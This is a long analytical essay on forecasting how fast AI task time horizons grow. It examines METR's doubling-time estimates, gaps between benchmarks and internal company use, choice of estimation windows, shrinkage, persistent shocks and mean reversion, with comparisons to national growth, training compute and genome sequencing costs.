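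The level of the 80% horizon is much less certain than its growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's estimate is about ten times too high, because tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects most of this variation, since they fit it to easy and hard tasks together. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason for the difference is that Moss treats METR's guesses at task length as if they were as accurate as timed attempts.

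Even if Moss is right, the correction shifts the level of the trend and barely changes its growth rate. The doubling time in Moss's exponential model is 4.3 months, close to METR's. Switching to the stricter 80% success threshold delays the one-month milestone from February 2029 to October 2030 without slowing growth.

Changing the definition of reliability can change the doubling time itself. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with human reliability, so the horizon becomes the task length up to which an AI succeeds more often than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period, with the same models and the same improvement. Success rates fall with task length for both AIs and people, and the new horizon is where the two curves cross. If their slopes are similar, a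 small rise in the AI curve moves the crossing a long way. With fixed slopes, a human curve 72% as steep as the AI curve would turn a doubling time of 6.8 months into 1.9.

### Real work inside AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Real work is often less tidy. In an August research update, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 submissions that METR's reviewers examined was good enough to merge without further work.

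A gap like this delays milestones in real work, but it doesn't change the doubling time unless the gap widens or narrows. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the length of the horizons varied widely. Horizons for using a computer through its screen, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is very large and widening. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI agents to work out the task length at which those agents succeed 80% of the time. Naam then compares this internal horizon with a benchmark figure, which is a METR horizon converted from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the same models, the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The best model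 available on 1 September 2026 has a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The companies' own reports support the claim of a large gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published three days before Naam's essay, reports that agents succeed at 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If the models' 80% horizon were 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes), they should complete well over 80% of those tasks.

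Human help also inflates some of the successes. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

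One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that ECI may be the wrong index for the comparison. Converting ECI scores to time horizons is delicate. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon four to six times as long, or more than 100 hours, which is far beyond anything METR can measure. The result also depends heavily on how many index points count as one doubling. GPT-5 scores 150 and has a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's new tasks. For a model that scores 174, the horizon is about 99 hours if a doubling takes five points, but 57 hours if it takes six. An error of this size matters, but it is far too small to explain a 33-fold gap. Still, Naam's largest ratios test an extrapolation from METR's data, not horizons that METR has measured.

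Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain much of the difference between the ratios of 133 and 33, because the larger ratio compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company. It can't explain the 33, which compares OpenAI's models with their own converted scores. Anthropic's internal horizon could still be much longer, but Naam complains that the company has not published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

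The objection about impossible tasks weakens the ratios most. Some requests inside a company may be impossible for any agent to fulfil, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions are wrong. If a fifth of requests at every length are like this, no model can ever exceed 80%, and its 80% horizon is zero however capable it is. Smaller shares also shorten the horizon. Take a model whose 80% horizon would otherwise be a fifth of its 50% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible, it has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its 80% horizon by more than half. If 19% are impossible, its 80% horizon is about 33 times shorter than it would otherwise be, which is enough to account for all of Naam's gap for OpenAI.

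OpenAI's 46% figure suggests that something like this is happening, though we can't tell from it how many requests are impossible. It implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two to three hours, 10 to 15 times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The success curve is therefore flatter than METR's usually is, which is what we would expect if agents often failed for reasons unrelated to task length. Vague instructions or unreliable agents would also flatten it. Whatever the cause, the gap between benchmark and workplace is probably much smaller at 50% than at 80%.

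Naam's most important claim about the pace of progress is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But over four months, the horizon would grow only 2.6-fold if it doubled every 89 days, and 1.5-fold if it doubled every 196 days. The 80% horizon is a poor way to tell these two rates apart because it is sensitive to a few percentage points of impossible requests.

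The tasks were probably changing as well. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level work as the year went on. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If the share of inference programming in a mix of these two kinds of work rose from a fifth to a half, overall success would fall from 68% to 52% without any agent getting worse. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. To measure the pace on real work, a company would have to keep a fixed sample of past requests and run each new model on it.

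## Fitting recent years or the whole history

Even on a fixed test, the measured pace depends on the estimation window, the span of past data used in the fit. A short window reflects a change in pace quickly, but it contains few models, so one unusually good or bad release can shift the estimate. A long window gives a steadier estimate, but if the pace has changed, it mixes the old pace with the new one.

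METR faced this choice before it published its first trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's paper, describes early work on models from 2023 and 2024. The doubling time across those models was about six months, but only two of them dated from 2023, and the doubling time for the 2024 models alone was about three months. The researchers decided that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. To extend the trend back to 2019, they wrote 66 tasks that take a person less than a minute, short enough to measure models as weak as GPT-2.

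The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The first column comes from that paper and the other two from METR's January 2026 revision.

| Models in the fit | Original tasks, data to early 2025 | Original tasks, data to late 2025 | Revised tasks, data to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 212 (171–249) | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 191 (longer tasks only) | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
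| Since 2024 | 104 | 109 | 89 |

Starting the fit later gives a shorter doubling time on the original tasks too. The first estimate for models since 2024 rested on six models, and Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in it than in the long-run figure. Still, adding the models released over the following nine months changed the estimate on the original tasks only from 104 days to 109.

### The noise in a short fit

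Doublings per year is a useful measure of pace because it is the slope of the line when time horizons are plotted on a base-2 logarithmic scale. A doubling time of 196 days is 1.9 doublings a year, 131 days is 2.8, and 89 days is 4.1.

Suppose n models come out at even intervals over T years, and their scores scatter around a straight line with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the slope is then about

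σ√12 / (T√n)

In general, this standard error is σ divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of the dates. Dates spread evenly over T years have a standard deviation of T/√12.

If models scatter around the trend line by half a doubling, so that a typical model is a factor of about 1.4 above or below it, and four new models come out each year, then seven years of data give an estimate of the pace with a standard error of 0.05 doublings a year. The standard error is 0.31 with two years of data and 0.87 with one. If the true pace is 4.1 doublings a year, 95% of two-year fits would give a doubling time between about 78 and 105 days. For one-year fits the range is 63 to 154 days, which is too wide to be very useful.

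### What the seven-month average contains

A long fit has a different problem. Suppose the slope changes once, after a fraction λ of the window, and the old and new lines meet at that point. A single line through the whole window then has the slope

(1 − w) × old slope + w × new slope, where w = (1 − λ)²(1 + 2λ)

For a change at the start of 2024 in data covering 2019 to 2025, λ is 5/7 and w is 0.20. The last two years make up 29% of the window, but their growth rate gets only 20% of the weight in the fitted slope.

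This is because a regression line weighs periods unequally. If s is the fraction of the window that has passed, growth at that moment gets a weight of 6s(1 − s), which is largest in the middle of the window and falls to zero at both ends. Adding up these weights from λ to 1 gives the formula for w. Growth in the middle counts most because it raises all the later points relative to all the earlier ones, while growth in the final month raises only the last point. In a seven-year fit, the final year gets a weight of less than 6%, so a line fitted to the whole history gives very little information about the current pace, even though it runs up to the present.

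It also means the seven-month average already includes some of the fast years. If the overall slope is 1.86 doublings a year and the slope was 4.1 for a fifth of the time, the earlier slope must have been about 1.3. That is one doubling every 280 days, or roughly nine months. (This calculation has to average the slopes, not the doubling times.) A forecaster who expects AI progress to fall back to its pace before the speed-up should therefore use a doubling time longer than seven months.

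This is only a rough illustration, since releases are not evenly spaced and the change may not have come on 1 January 2024. We can check it against METR's own horizons. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes on the revised tasks. That is 6.8 doublings in 1,726 days, or one every 256 days. The earlier pace was slower than the average, but by this measure the doubling time was closer to eight months than nine.

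Most of the difference arises because the formula assumes that the two lines meet, and the 89-day line doesn't meet the older one. Counting back from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at 89 days per doubling gives a horizon of just under one minute for November 2023, about a quarter of what METR measured. Between the November 2023 model and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon actually doubled every 116 days. With that pace and a break in November 2023, the formula gives an earlier doubling time of 243 days, close to the direct measurement.

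The early pace is uncertain too. Ending the fit at the first GPT-4, from March 2023, gives a doubling time of 222 days, and using the November model's horizon on the original tasks gives 216 days. These estimates are all longer than 196 days. About eight months seems a fair estimate of the early doubling time.

### How much old data to keep

Discarding all the data from before a change of pace removes the bias, but it can also discard useful information. The next table shows the typical error in the estimate of the current pace, in doublings a year, counting both noise and bias. It uses the assumptions of the noise example (four models a year, scatter of half a doubling), with a change of pace two years ago.

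| Window | Pace never changed | Pace rose by 0.5 | Pace rose by 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Last two years | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Last three years | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| All seven years | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.25 |

After a small speed-up, fitting the two years since the change plus one year from before it gives almost a third less error than fitting the two years alone. Including the earlier year more than doubles the error if the speed-up is large, such as the rise from 1.3 to 4.1 in the METR illustration. Even then, the error is smaller than when fitting only the last year, which discards half of the data from after the speed-up.

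Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved a general version of this result. The best window includes more data from before the break when the break is small, when little time has passed since it, and when the older data are less noisy than the newer data. In the simplest case, a forecaster is estimating an average growth rate from equally noisy observations, and their formula for the best share of old data in the window becomes

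1 / (2 × observations since the break × d²)

where d is the size of the break divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With eight observations since a break half as large as the noise, a quarter of the window should be old data. If the break is as large as the noise, the share falls to a sixteenth.

In practice, the forecaster knows neither the date of the break nor its size. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series with known breaks to see which methods forecast best. Putting estimates of the date and size into the formula usually gave slightly worse forecasts than dropping all data before the estimated date, because errors in both estimates affect the choice of window. They also tried cross-validation, which picks the window that would have best forecast the last quarter of the data, and pooling, which averages the forecasts from every window above a minimum length.

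No method was best in every case. In series of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, dropping the data before the estimated break cut the squared forecast error by 60% compared with using the full history, while pooling cut it by 44%. With a break half as large, pooling cut the error by 21% and dropping the earlier data cut it by 14%. With no break, both methods did 2% to 3% worse than the full history. A large break is easy to locate, so it is better to estimate its date and drop the earlier data. When the break is small, it is better to pool than to rely on an estimated date.

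On those results, the 2024 speed-up looks large enough to justify dropping most of the older data. But METR's trend has fewer than 20 frontier models, not 100 observations, and the date of the change is uncertain by months. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend that a window contain at least two or three observations for every quantity the fit estimates. A straight line has two such quantities and so needs four to six models, which means forecasters should give almost no weight to a doubling time based on the latest three releases.

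### Averaging, discounting and shrinkage

A forecaster can also avoid choosing one window, most simply by averaging the slopes from several. The mean of METR's three slopes on the revised tasks (1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year) is 2.9, or a doubling time of 125 days. Models released since 2024 are in all three fits and those from before 2023 are in only one, so the average gives recent data more weight without ignoring the rest.

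Discounting does this more smoothly. The forecaster fits one line to the whole history but gives older models less weight, for example by halving the weight for each year of age. If the data cover seven years evenly, this raises the last two years' contribution to the slope from 20% to 47%. Halving the weight every six months raises it to 77%. With a pace of 1.3 doublings a year before 2024 and 4.1 afterwards, the two half-lives give doubling times of about 140 and 106 days. The forecaster now has to choose a half-life instead of a window, and that choice matters nearly as much.

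Bayesian shrinkage makes the reasoning more explicit. It starts from the long-run pace and moves towards the recent one by an amount that depends on how reliable the recent measurement is:

estimate = long-run pace + B × (recent pace − long-run pace), where B = v² / (v² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the recent slope, and v is how much the true pace typically differs from its long-run value. If s is small compared with v, B is close to one and the estimate stays near the recent slope. As s grows, the estimate moves toward the long-run value.

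If the long-run pace is METR's 1.86 doublings a year and the recent pace is 4.1, with s at 0.6 and v at 1, then B is 0.74 and the estimate is 3.5 doublings a year, or one every 104 days. If the recent slope is twice as uncertain, with s at 1.2, B falls to 0.41 and the estimate becomes one doubling every 131 days. Halving v instead has the same effect.

The least reliable input is v, which measures how changeable the pace is. METR's series contains perhaps one clear change of pace, which is hardly enough to estimate v, so it has to come from judgement or from the history of other technologies. The example also partly double counts the recent years, because the long-run average includes them. Shrinking towards the pre-2024 pace of 1.3 avoids this and gives a doubling time of 109 days instead of 104.

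With these settings, all the methods give a current doubling time of 104 to 140 days, or about three and a half to four and a half months. They use the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But getting back near seven months requires rather extreme assumptions. For shrinkage to give even 180 days in the first example, v would have to be about 0.17, meaning that the pace almost never moves far from its average.

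Applying shrinkage to the recent doubling time corrects for luck in measuring the current pace. Assuming that the pace will fall later is a separate adjustment, and a forecaster who makes both needs a reason for each.

### Errors that carry over from one model to the next

The standard errors so far assume that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the previous model's. This is doubtful for AI. If a company finds a better way to train models, its next models keep the gain and competitors often copy the method, so a model above the trend line is likely to be followed by others above it.

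Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared two ways of describing such a series. In the first, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a fixed line, and each year's deviation disappears the next year. In the second, a random walk with drift, each value builds on the last:

this year's value = last year's value + average change + new shock

In the second model, a random walk, the shocks stay in the series and accumulate. To test it, Farmer and Lafond took cost data for 53 improving technologies, from transistors to beer, and repeatedly picked a past date and forecast later costs using only the data before it. Using five past changes at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The random walk predicted better on average than the fixed line, especially over short periods.

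When METR's trend is fitted to a short period, persistent shocks make the usual confidence interval for the slope much too narrow. A run of good shocks looks just like a steeper slope. The points lie close to the steeper line, so the residuals are small and the standard formula gives a small standard error.

If the horizon follows a random walk with quarterly shocks of half a doubling, the regression slope from two years of data has a true standard error of about 0.77 doublings a year, but the standard formula would typically give about 0.22. At an estimated pace of 4.1 doublings a year, the formula's 95% interval for the doubling time would be 80 to 100 days, while an interval based on the true standard error would be about 65 to 141. For a seven-year fit, the true standard error is about 0.41 and the formula gives 0.06. The seven-year fit is still more precise than the two-year fit, but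 only by a factor of about two, whereas with independent errors the factor was more than six.

Shocks of that size are realistic. METR's horizon rose by 1.0 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, 0.8 from o3 to GPT-5, and 0.6 from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. A steady doubling time of 89 days would have produced 0.6, 1.3 and 1.2. Some of these gaps are measurement error, which need not carry over to later models, so the truth probably lies between the two descriptions.

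METR's published intervals do not account for this problem. METR calculates them by resampling tasks and attempts, which captures the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. But if several neighbouring models score above the trend by chance, they change the slope of the fitted line, and they stay in the data however often METR resamples the tasks. The interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 therefore understates the uncertainty about the underlying pace.

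Farmer and Lafond also derived how far wrong a forecast is likely to be. If the shocks have standard deviation K and the forecaster estimates the pace from m past changes, the expected squared error f steps ahead is

K² × (f + f²/m) × (m − 1)/(m − 3)

The f term comes from future shocks, which more past data cannremove. The f²/m term comes from error in the estimated pace. The two terms are equal when f equals m, so error in the pace becomes the larger source of uncertainty once the forecast covers a longer period than the window of past data. The last factor corrects for estimating K from the same few changes.

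If the pace never changed and quarterly shocks are half a doubling, a forecast two years ahead has a typical error of 2.4 doublings with a two-year window and 1.7 with a seven-year one. If the pace did change in 2024 and then holds, extending the seven-month average doubling time for two years falls short by about 4.5 doublings from bias alone. Over two years, missing a real change therefore causes a much larger error than the noise in a short window.

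The real uncertainty may be larger than in this example. Farmer and Lafond found that successive shocks tend to be in the same direction. If half of each quarter's shock repeats in the next quarter, the error of a two-year forecast from a two-year window is nearly 30% larger. They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, with yearly noise equal to roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement, compared with only a quarter in the example. However, the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months, so this pattern may not extend to something that doubles every three months.

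Farmer and Lafond's data give some support to people who extend long trends. Several of the 53 series contain clear changes of pace, which they left in but did not model. The changes added to the errors but were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

### How a later model inherits the choice

Other researchers build METR's published doubling times into their own models, and in doing so adopt METR's choice of which years to fit. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating because AI does more of the research, with no growth in computing hardware or human staff.

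In that model, two things have to improve fast enough: the share of research tasks AI can do (capability), and the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of computing power (efficiency). For each one, Tadepalli calculates a return, which has to exceed one for the acceleration to sustain itself. The time horizon enters through capability:

capability return = (k × s × horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × research staff growth)

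The constant k, set at 1.31, converts growth in the horizon into growth in the share of tasks AI can do. The share s of horizon growth that comes from software rather than more computing power is set at 46%. The constant σ, set at 0.61, measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another, and is unrelated to the scatter in the earlier formula. Research staff grow at 0.86 a year on a natural logarithmic scale.

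For horizon growth, Tadepalli uses METR's doubling time since 2023, which is 131 days. On the same scale, that is 1.93 a year, and METR's interval is 1.57 to 2.36. Tadepalli chose this period because it better matches the time in which companies have used frontier AI for research. It also matches the staff figures, which mostly cover the years since late 2022. That is a good reason, since a ratio of two growth rates means little if they come from different periods.

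The capability return is 3.45. It is proportional to horizon growth, so the 196-day doubling time would give about 2.3 and the 89-day one about 5.1. All three are well above one. The efficiency return, which does not depend on the time horizon, is only 1.07, so at the central estimates efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle, whichever window Tadepalli uses.

The choice of period matters more when the other inputs also vary. Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. If the doubling time is fixed and the other inputs are still drawn from the same ranges, that share is roughly estimated at about 39% for a doubling time of 196 days and 54% for 89 days.

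Yet Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis attributes essentially none of the uncertainty in the result to horizon growth, because the range for that input, 107 to 161 days, covers only the sampling error within one window. The 196-day and 89-day doubling times both lie outside it. To include uncertainty about which window to fit, a model like this would have to draw the window at random too, or use a range wide enough to contain all three doubling times.

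## What it means for a growth rate to revert to its average

A forecaster can accept that AI has been improving unusually fast and still expect the pace to fall back. Statisticians call that tendency mean reversion. In the simplest case, the expected gap between a growth rate and its long-run average shrinks by the same proportion in every period:

expected gap after h periods = φʰ × gap today

Here φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, half the gap remains after one period and a quarter after two. If φ is 1, the gap never closes, so today's pace is the best forecast for any date. If φ is 0, the gap closes at once, and the recent pace doesn't help predict the future pace.

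### The pace falls back but the gains remain

Suppose a time horizon doubles twice a year for a long time, then four times in a single year. At the end of that year it is four times as long as it would have been on the old trend. If the pace then reverts to two doublings a year, the horizon keeps growing from the higher level and stays at four times the old trend. On a log plot, the new line runs parallel to the old one, two doublings above it.

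The horizon would return to its old trend line only if growth dropped below two doublings a year for a while. At one doubling a year, the return would take two years. A forecaster who thinks AI has run ahead of its trend line and will fall back to it is predicting this deeper slowdown, which needs its own evidence. A plateau is more extreme, because growth stops altogether.

Mean reversion is a prediction that a real speed-up will fade. Regression to the mean sounds similar but concerns luck in the estimate. When a measured pace is unusually high, luck has probably helped to make it high. In the example, perhaps the horizon really doubled only twice in the fast year, and the last few models happened to score well. Later models would then score close to the old line, and there would be no lasting lead because there was never a speed-up. Shrinkage corrects for this kind of luck.

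### How much a fading speed-up adds

If the excess over the long-run pace fades smoothly, the model needs three numbers: the recent pace R and the long-run pace L, both in doublings a year, and the rate κ (kappa) at which the excess decays.

pace after t years = L + (R − L) × e^(−κt)

Adding up the excess over all future years gives the extra doublings compared with an immediate return to the long-run pace:

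total extra doublings = (R − L) / κ

A recent doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to 3.33 doublings a year, and METR's 2019–2025 average of 196 days is equivalent to 1.86, so the excess is 1.47 doublings a year. If half of the excess disappears each year, κ is ln 2, or 0.69, and the speed-up adds 2.1 doublings in total.

| Years from now | Doubling time (days) | Extra doublings so far |
|---|---|---|
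| 0 | 110 | 0 |
| 1 | 141 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 164 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 178 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 191 | 2.1 |

At 196 days each, 2.1 doublings take about 14 months. The horizon would therefore reach any distant threshold about 14 months sooner than if the pace had dropped to its average immediately. Growth would still slow a lot. Over five years the horizon would double 11.4 times, compared with 16.7 times if the recent pace held.

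The lead is proportional to the half-life, so a half-life of two years would give a lead of 27 months. The half-life is very hard to estimate before a slowdown has begun.

### Damped trends

Business forecasters have used a close relative of this model since the 1980s. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a method that shrinks the trend a little more with each period ahead:

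forecast h periods ahead = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × current trend

If sales are rising by 10 units a month and φ is 0.9, the forecast adds 9 units next month, 8.1 the month after and 7.3 the month after that. The total increase never exceeds 90. The standard damped trend shrinks the whole trend towards zero, so the forecast levels off. To get the fading-excess model, a forecaster would damp only the part of the trend above its long-run rate.

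Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition. It beat methods that extend the trend in a straight line, especially for forecasts far ahead. In a later review, *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015), Gardner knew of only one study in which another method had been more accurate. That study was the M3 competition of 2000, which had 3,003 series. The winning method turned out to be equivalent to using half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. When software chose φ separately for each M3 series, it damped the trend in 84% of them and removed almost all of the trend in about half of those. It kept the trend at full strength in only about 12% of the series.

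That is a strong record, though much of it comes from the method's inventors. Gardner reviewed 65 studies of related methods on real data and found only seven that considered the damped trend, five of them Gardner's own. The record also comes mostly from noisy business data. When a trend is strong and the noise is small, as with METR's horizons, the software sets φ close to 1. The forecast is then nearly a straight line. Gardner warns that the method may forecast too little growth for strongly trending series.

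Gardner is also sceptical of other forecasting researchers' advice to damp a short-term trend towards the long-term one when the two point in different directions: "I know of no evidence to support damping toward the long-term trend". Every lasting change of pace looks at first like a temporary departure from the old trend, so the rule would miss all of them. Sales of a maturing product, for example, slow down permanently, and a forecaster who expected the old growth to resume would order far too much stock. So the competitions give good reason to distrust erratic trends, but they do not show that a fast trend returns to its historical average.

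### A gradual fade or a sudden switch

The pace might also stay high for a while and then drop suddenly. In a Markov switching model, a series is in one of a few states, such as fast growth and slow growth, and has a fixed chance of changing state in each period. The chance that the fast state ends next month is the same however long it has lasted.

Gardner gives the damped trend a similar interpretation, in which a series consists of segments with constant trends, each of which can end suddenly. A forecast that fades smoothly can therefore be right on average even if the series itself never does. The average length of a segment is φ / (1 − φ) periods. That is nine periods when φ is 0.9 but only one when φ is 0.5, in which case Gardner thinks it would be foolish to extend any trend. McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, developed this interpretation into a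 formal justification for the method.

The same holds for the AI example. Suppose the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until some unknown date, then doubles every 196 days permanently. If the chance of a switch is constant over time, with an even chance that it comes within a year, the fast period lasts 1.44 years on average. The expected pace at each future date equals the pace in the table, and the expected gain is again 2.1 doublings.

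The lead is always 14 months with a smooth fade, but it varies widely with a sudden switch. The median lead is then nine and a half months, which is below the average because a few long fast periods pull the average up. There is a one in ten chance that the lead is under a month and a half, and the same chance that it is over two and a half years. A forecaster who thinks a sudden switch is plausible should give a much wider range of dates than they would for a smooth fade.

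### Countries' growth rates

Economists have studied mean reversion most thoroughly in the growth of countries. Pritchett and Summers's *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014) examines whether China and India were likely to keep growing as fast as they had in the 2000s. The paper measures how well a country's growth in income per person in one decade predicts its growth in the next, using data on up to 142 countries since 1950.

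A country's past growth predicts very little about its later growth. On average, a country that grew one percentage point faster than the others in one decade grew about 0.3 points faster in the next. Past growth explained between 6% and 13% of the differences in growth between countries a decade later. Fast growth lasted longer than slow growth. After a decade, countries that had grown faster than average kept 44% of their gap from the average, compared with 7% for countries that had grown more slowly.

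Their title refers to regression to the mean, but the figures suggest that fast growth was partly luck and partly a real advantage that faded. If countries had fixed growth rates and the rest was luck, a fast decade would predict growth equally well one decade or three decades later, because the luck would already be gone after the first. Instead, the 0.32 for neighbouring decades falls to 0.18 with one decade in between and 0.07 with two. We would expect roughly those figures if a bit under half of a fast decade's excess growth was luck and the real part then shrank by a bit under half every ten years. This reading is rough because the figures cover different sets of countries and decades.

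Pritchett and Summers also looked at 28 episodes in which a country grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years. Of the 21 that had ended by 2010, 19 ended in slower growth, and median growth afterwards was 2.1%, almost exactly the world average. Only Gabon, Jordan and Ecuador then became poorer. After the other 16 episodes, the countries kept their gains and went on growing, some more slowly than the average and some faster. Brazil, which had been growing at 5.2% a year, plateaued, with almost no growth in income per person from 1980 to 2002.

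Some exceptions lasted for decades. Taiwan grew at nearly 7% for 32 years, South Korea spent 29 years above 6%, and China had been above 6% for 33 years when the data ended. Extending Denmark's growth rate from before the First World War, 1.9% a year, would have predicted its income per person in 2010 to within about 1.3%. But Denmark had been growing at close to the average rate all along, so a forecast of reversion would have given nearly the same answer.

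Pritchett and Summers conclude that forecasters should assume a growth rate will revert to its average unless they have an argument that it will persist. Their answer to why growth in China and India would slow is "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does." Professional forecasters seem to allow too little for reversion. In October 2013, the International Monetary Fund published forecasts in which about 0.48 of a country's lead in growth persisted, whereas about 0.26 had persisted in comparable past periods.

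### Computing power for training AI

The computation used to train AI models has also grown at different rates over time. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported a 300,000-fold increase, with a doubling time of 3.4 months, between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that played the board game Go.

That pace did not last. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov that found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found a doubling time of about six months for 2010 to 2022.

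Some of the apparent slowdown was regression to the mean. AlphaGo Zero and a sister system, AlphaGo Master, used far more computation than anything else at the time. They made the growth trend steeper in OpenAI's data, where they came at the end, and flatter in Lyzhov's, where they came at the start. Epoch AI excluded both systems from its data, which ran to May 2024, and still found a slowdown around 2018, though a smaller one. After that, computation for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year, doubling every 5.8 months. Including the two systems lengthens the doubling time to about seven months.

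Over the longer term, the faster growth in training computation has persisted, and after sixteen years there is no sign of a return to the pre-2010 pace. Before 2010, computation doubled about every 21 months, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Even if OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was right for its period, about half of the increase over the old pace remained after the later slowdown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020.

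A forecaster using either rate in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero came out, would have been far off. By the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the old 21-month doubling time implied an eightfold increase over AlphaGo Zero, and the 3.4-month one implied an increase of about 570,000-fold. The actual increase was about 100-fold, so assuming full reversion gave a forecast 12 times too low, and extending the recent trend gave one more than 5,000 times too high. AlphaGo Zero's unusual size makes the second error look worse, but that error would have been enormous from any reasonable starting point.

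AI chip sales went through a similar change more recently. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so its doubling time rose from under five months to about nine. Companies kept the chips they had bought during the surge, and quarterly sales kept rising from the higher level.

### The cost of reading a genome

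DNA sequencing had one of the sharpest speed-ups of any technology. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the full series in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The halving times in the table are calculated from the costs at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
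|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 34 months |

The speed-up began when sequencing centres switched to a new generation of machines in January 2008. The method of calculating the cost changed too. *Cost Categories*, from NHGRI, explains that the older machines had to read each stretch of the genome six times on average, while most of the newer machines, whose reads were shorter, had to read it 30 times. The newer figures also assume that scientists already have a reference genome to compare the pieces with. These changes affect the size of the 2008 drop, but they are much too small to explain a 900-fold fall in four years.

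After 2011 the cost of sequencing a genome fell more slowly than it had before the speed-up. A forecaster who extended the five-month halving time from October 2011 would have predicted a cost of about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022. One who expected a full return to the old 20-month halving time would have predicted about $86, and the actual cost was more than six times that.

Even so, most of the gains remained. If costs had halved every 20 months from the start, a genome would have cost about $14,000 in 2022, 26 times the actual price. Costs were 7.4 halvings ahead of the old trend in 2011 and still 4.7 ahead in 2022. If the lead kept shrinking at that rate, it would take another 18 years to disappear.

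### Were these cases picked for their outcome?

Most famous bursts of growth ended. The DNA cost curve is not a random draw from the history of technology, because people remember it for its four extraordinary years, and growth after an extraordinary period is nearly always slower. Denmark has the opposite problem because, as Pritchett and Summers point out, steady growth is part of what makes a country rich today. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890, but people don't use it as an example of a reliable long trend.

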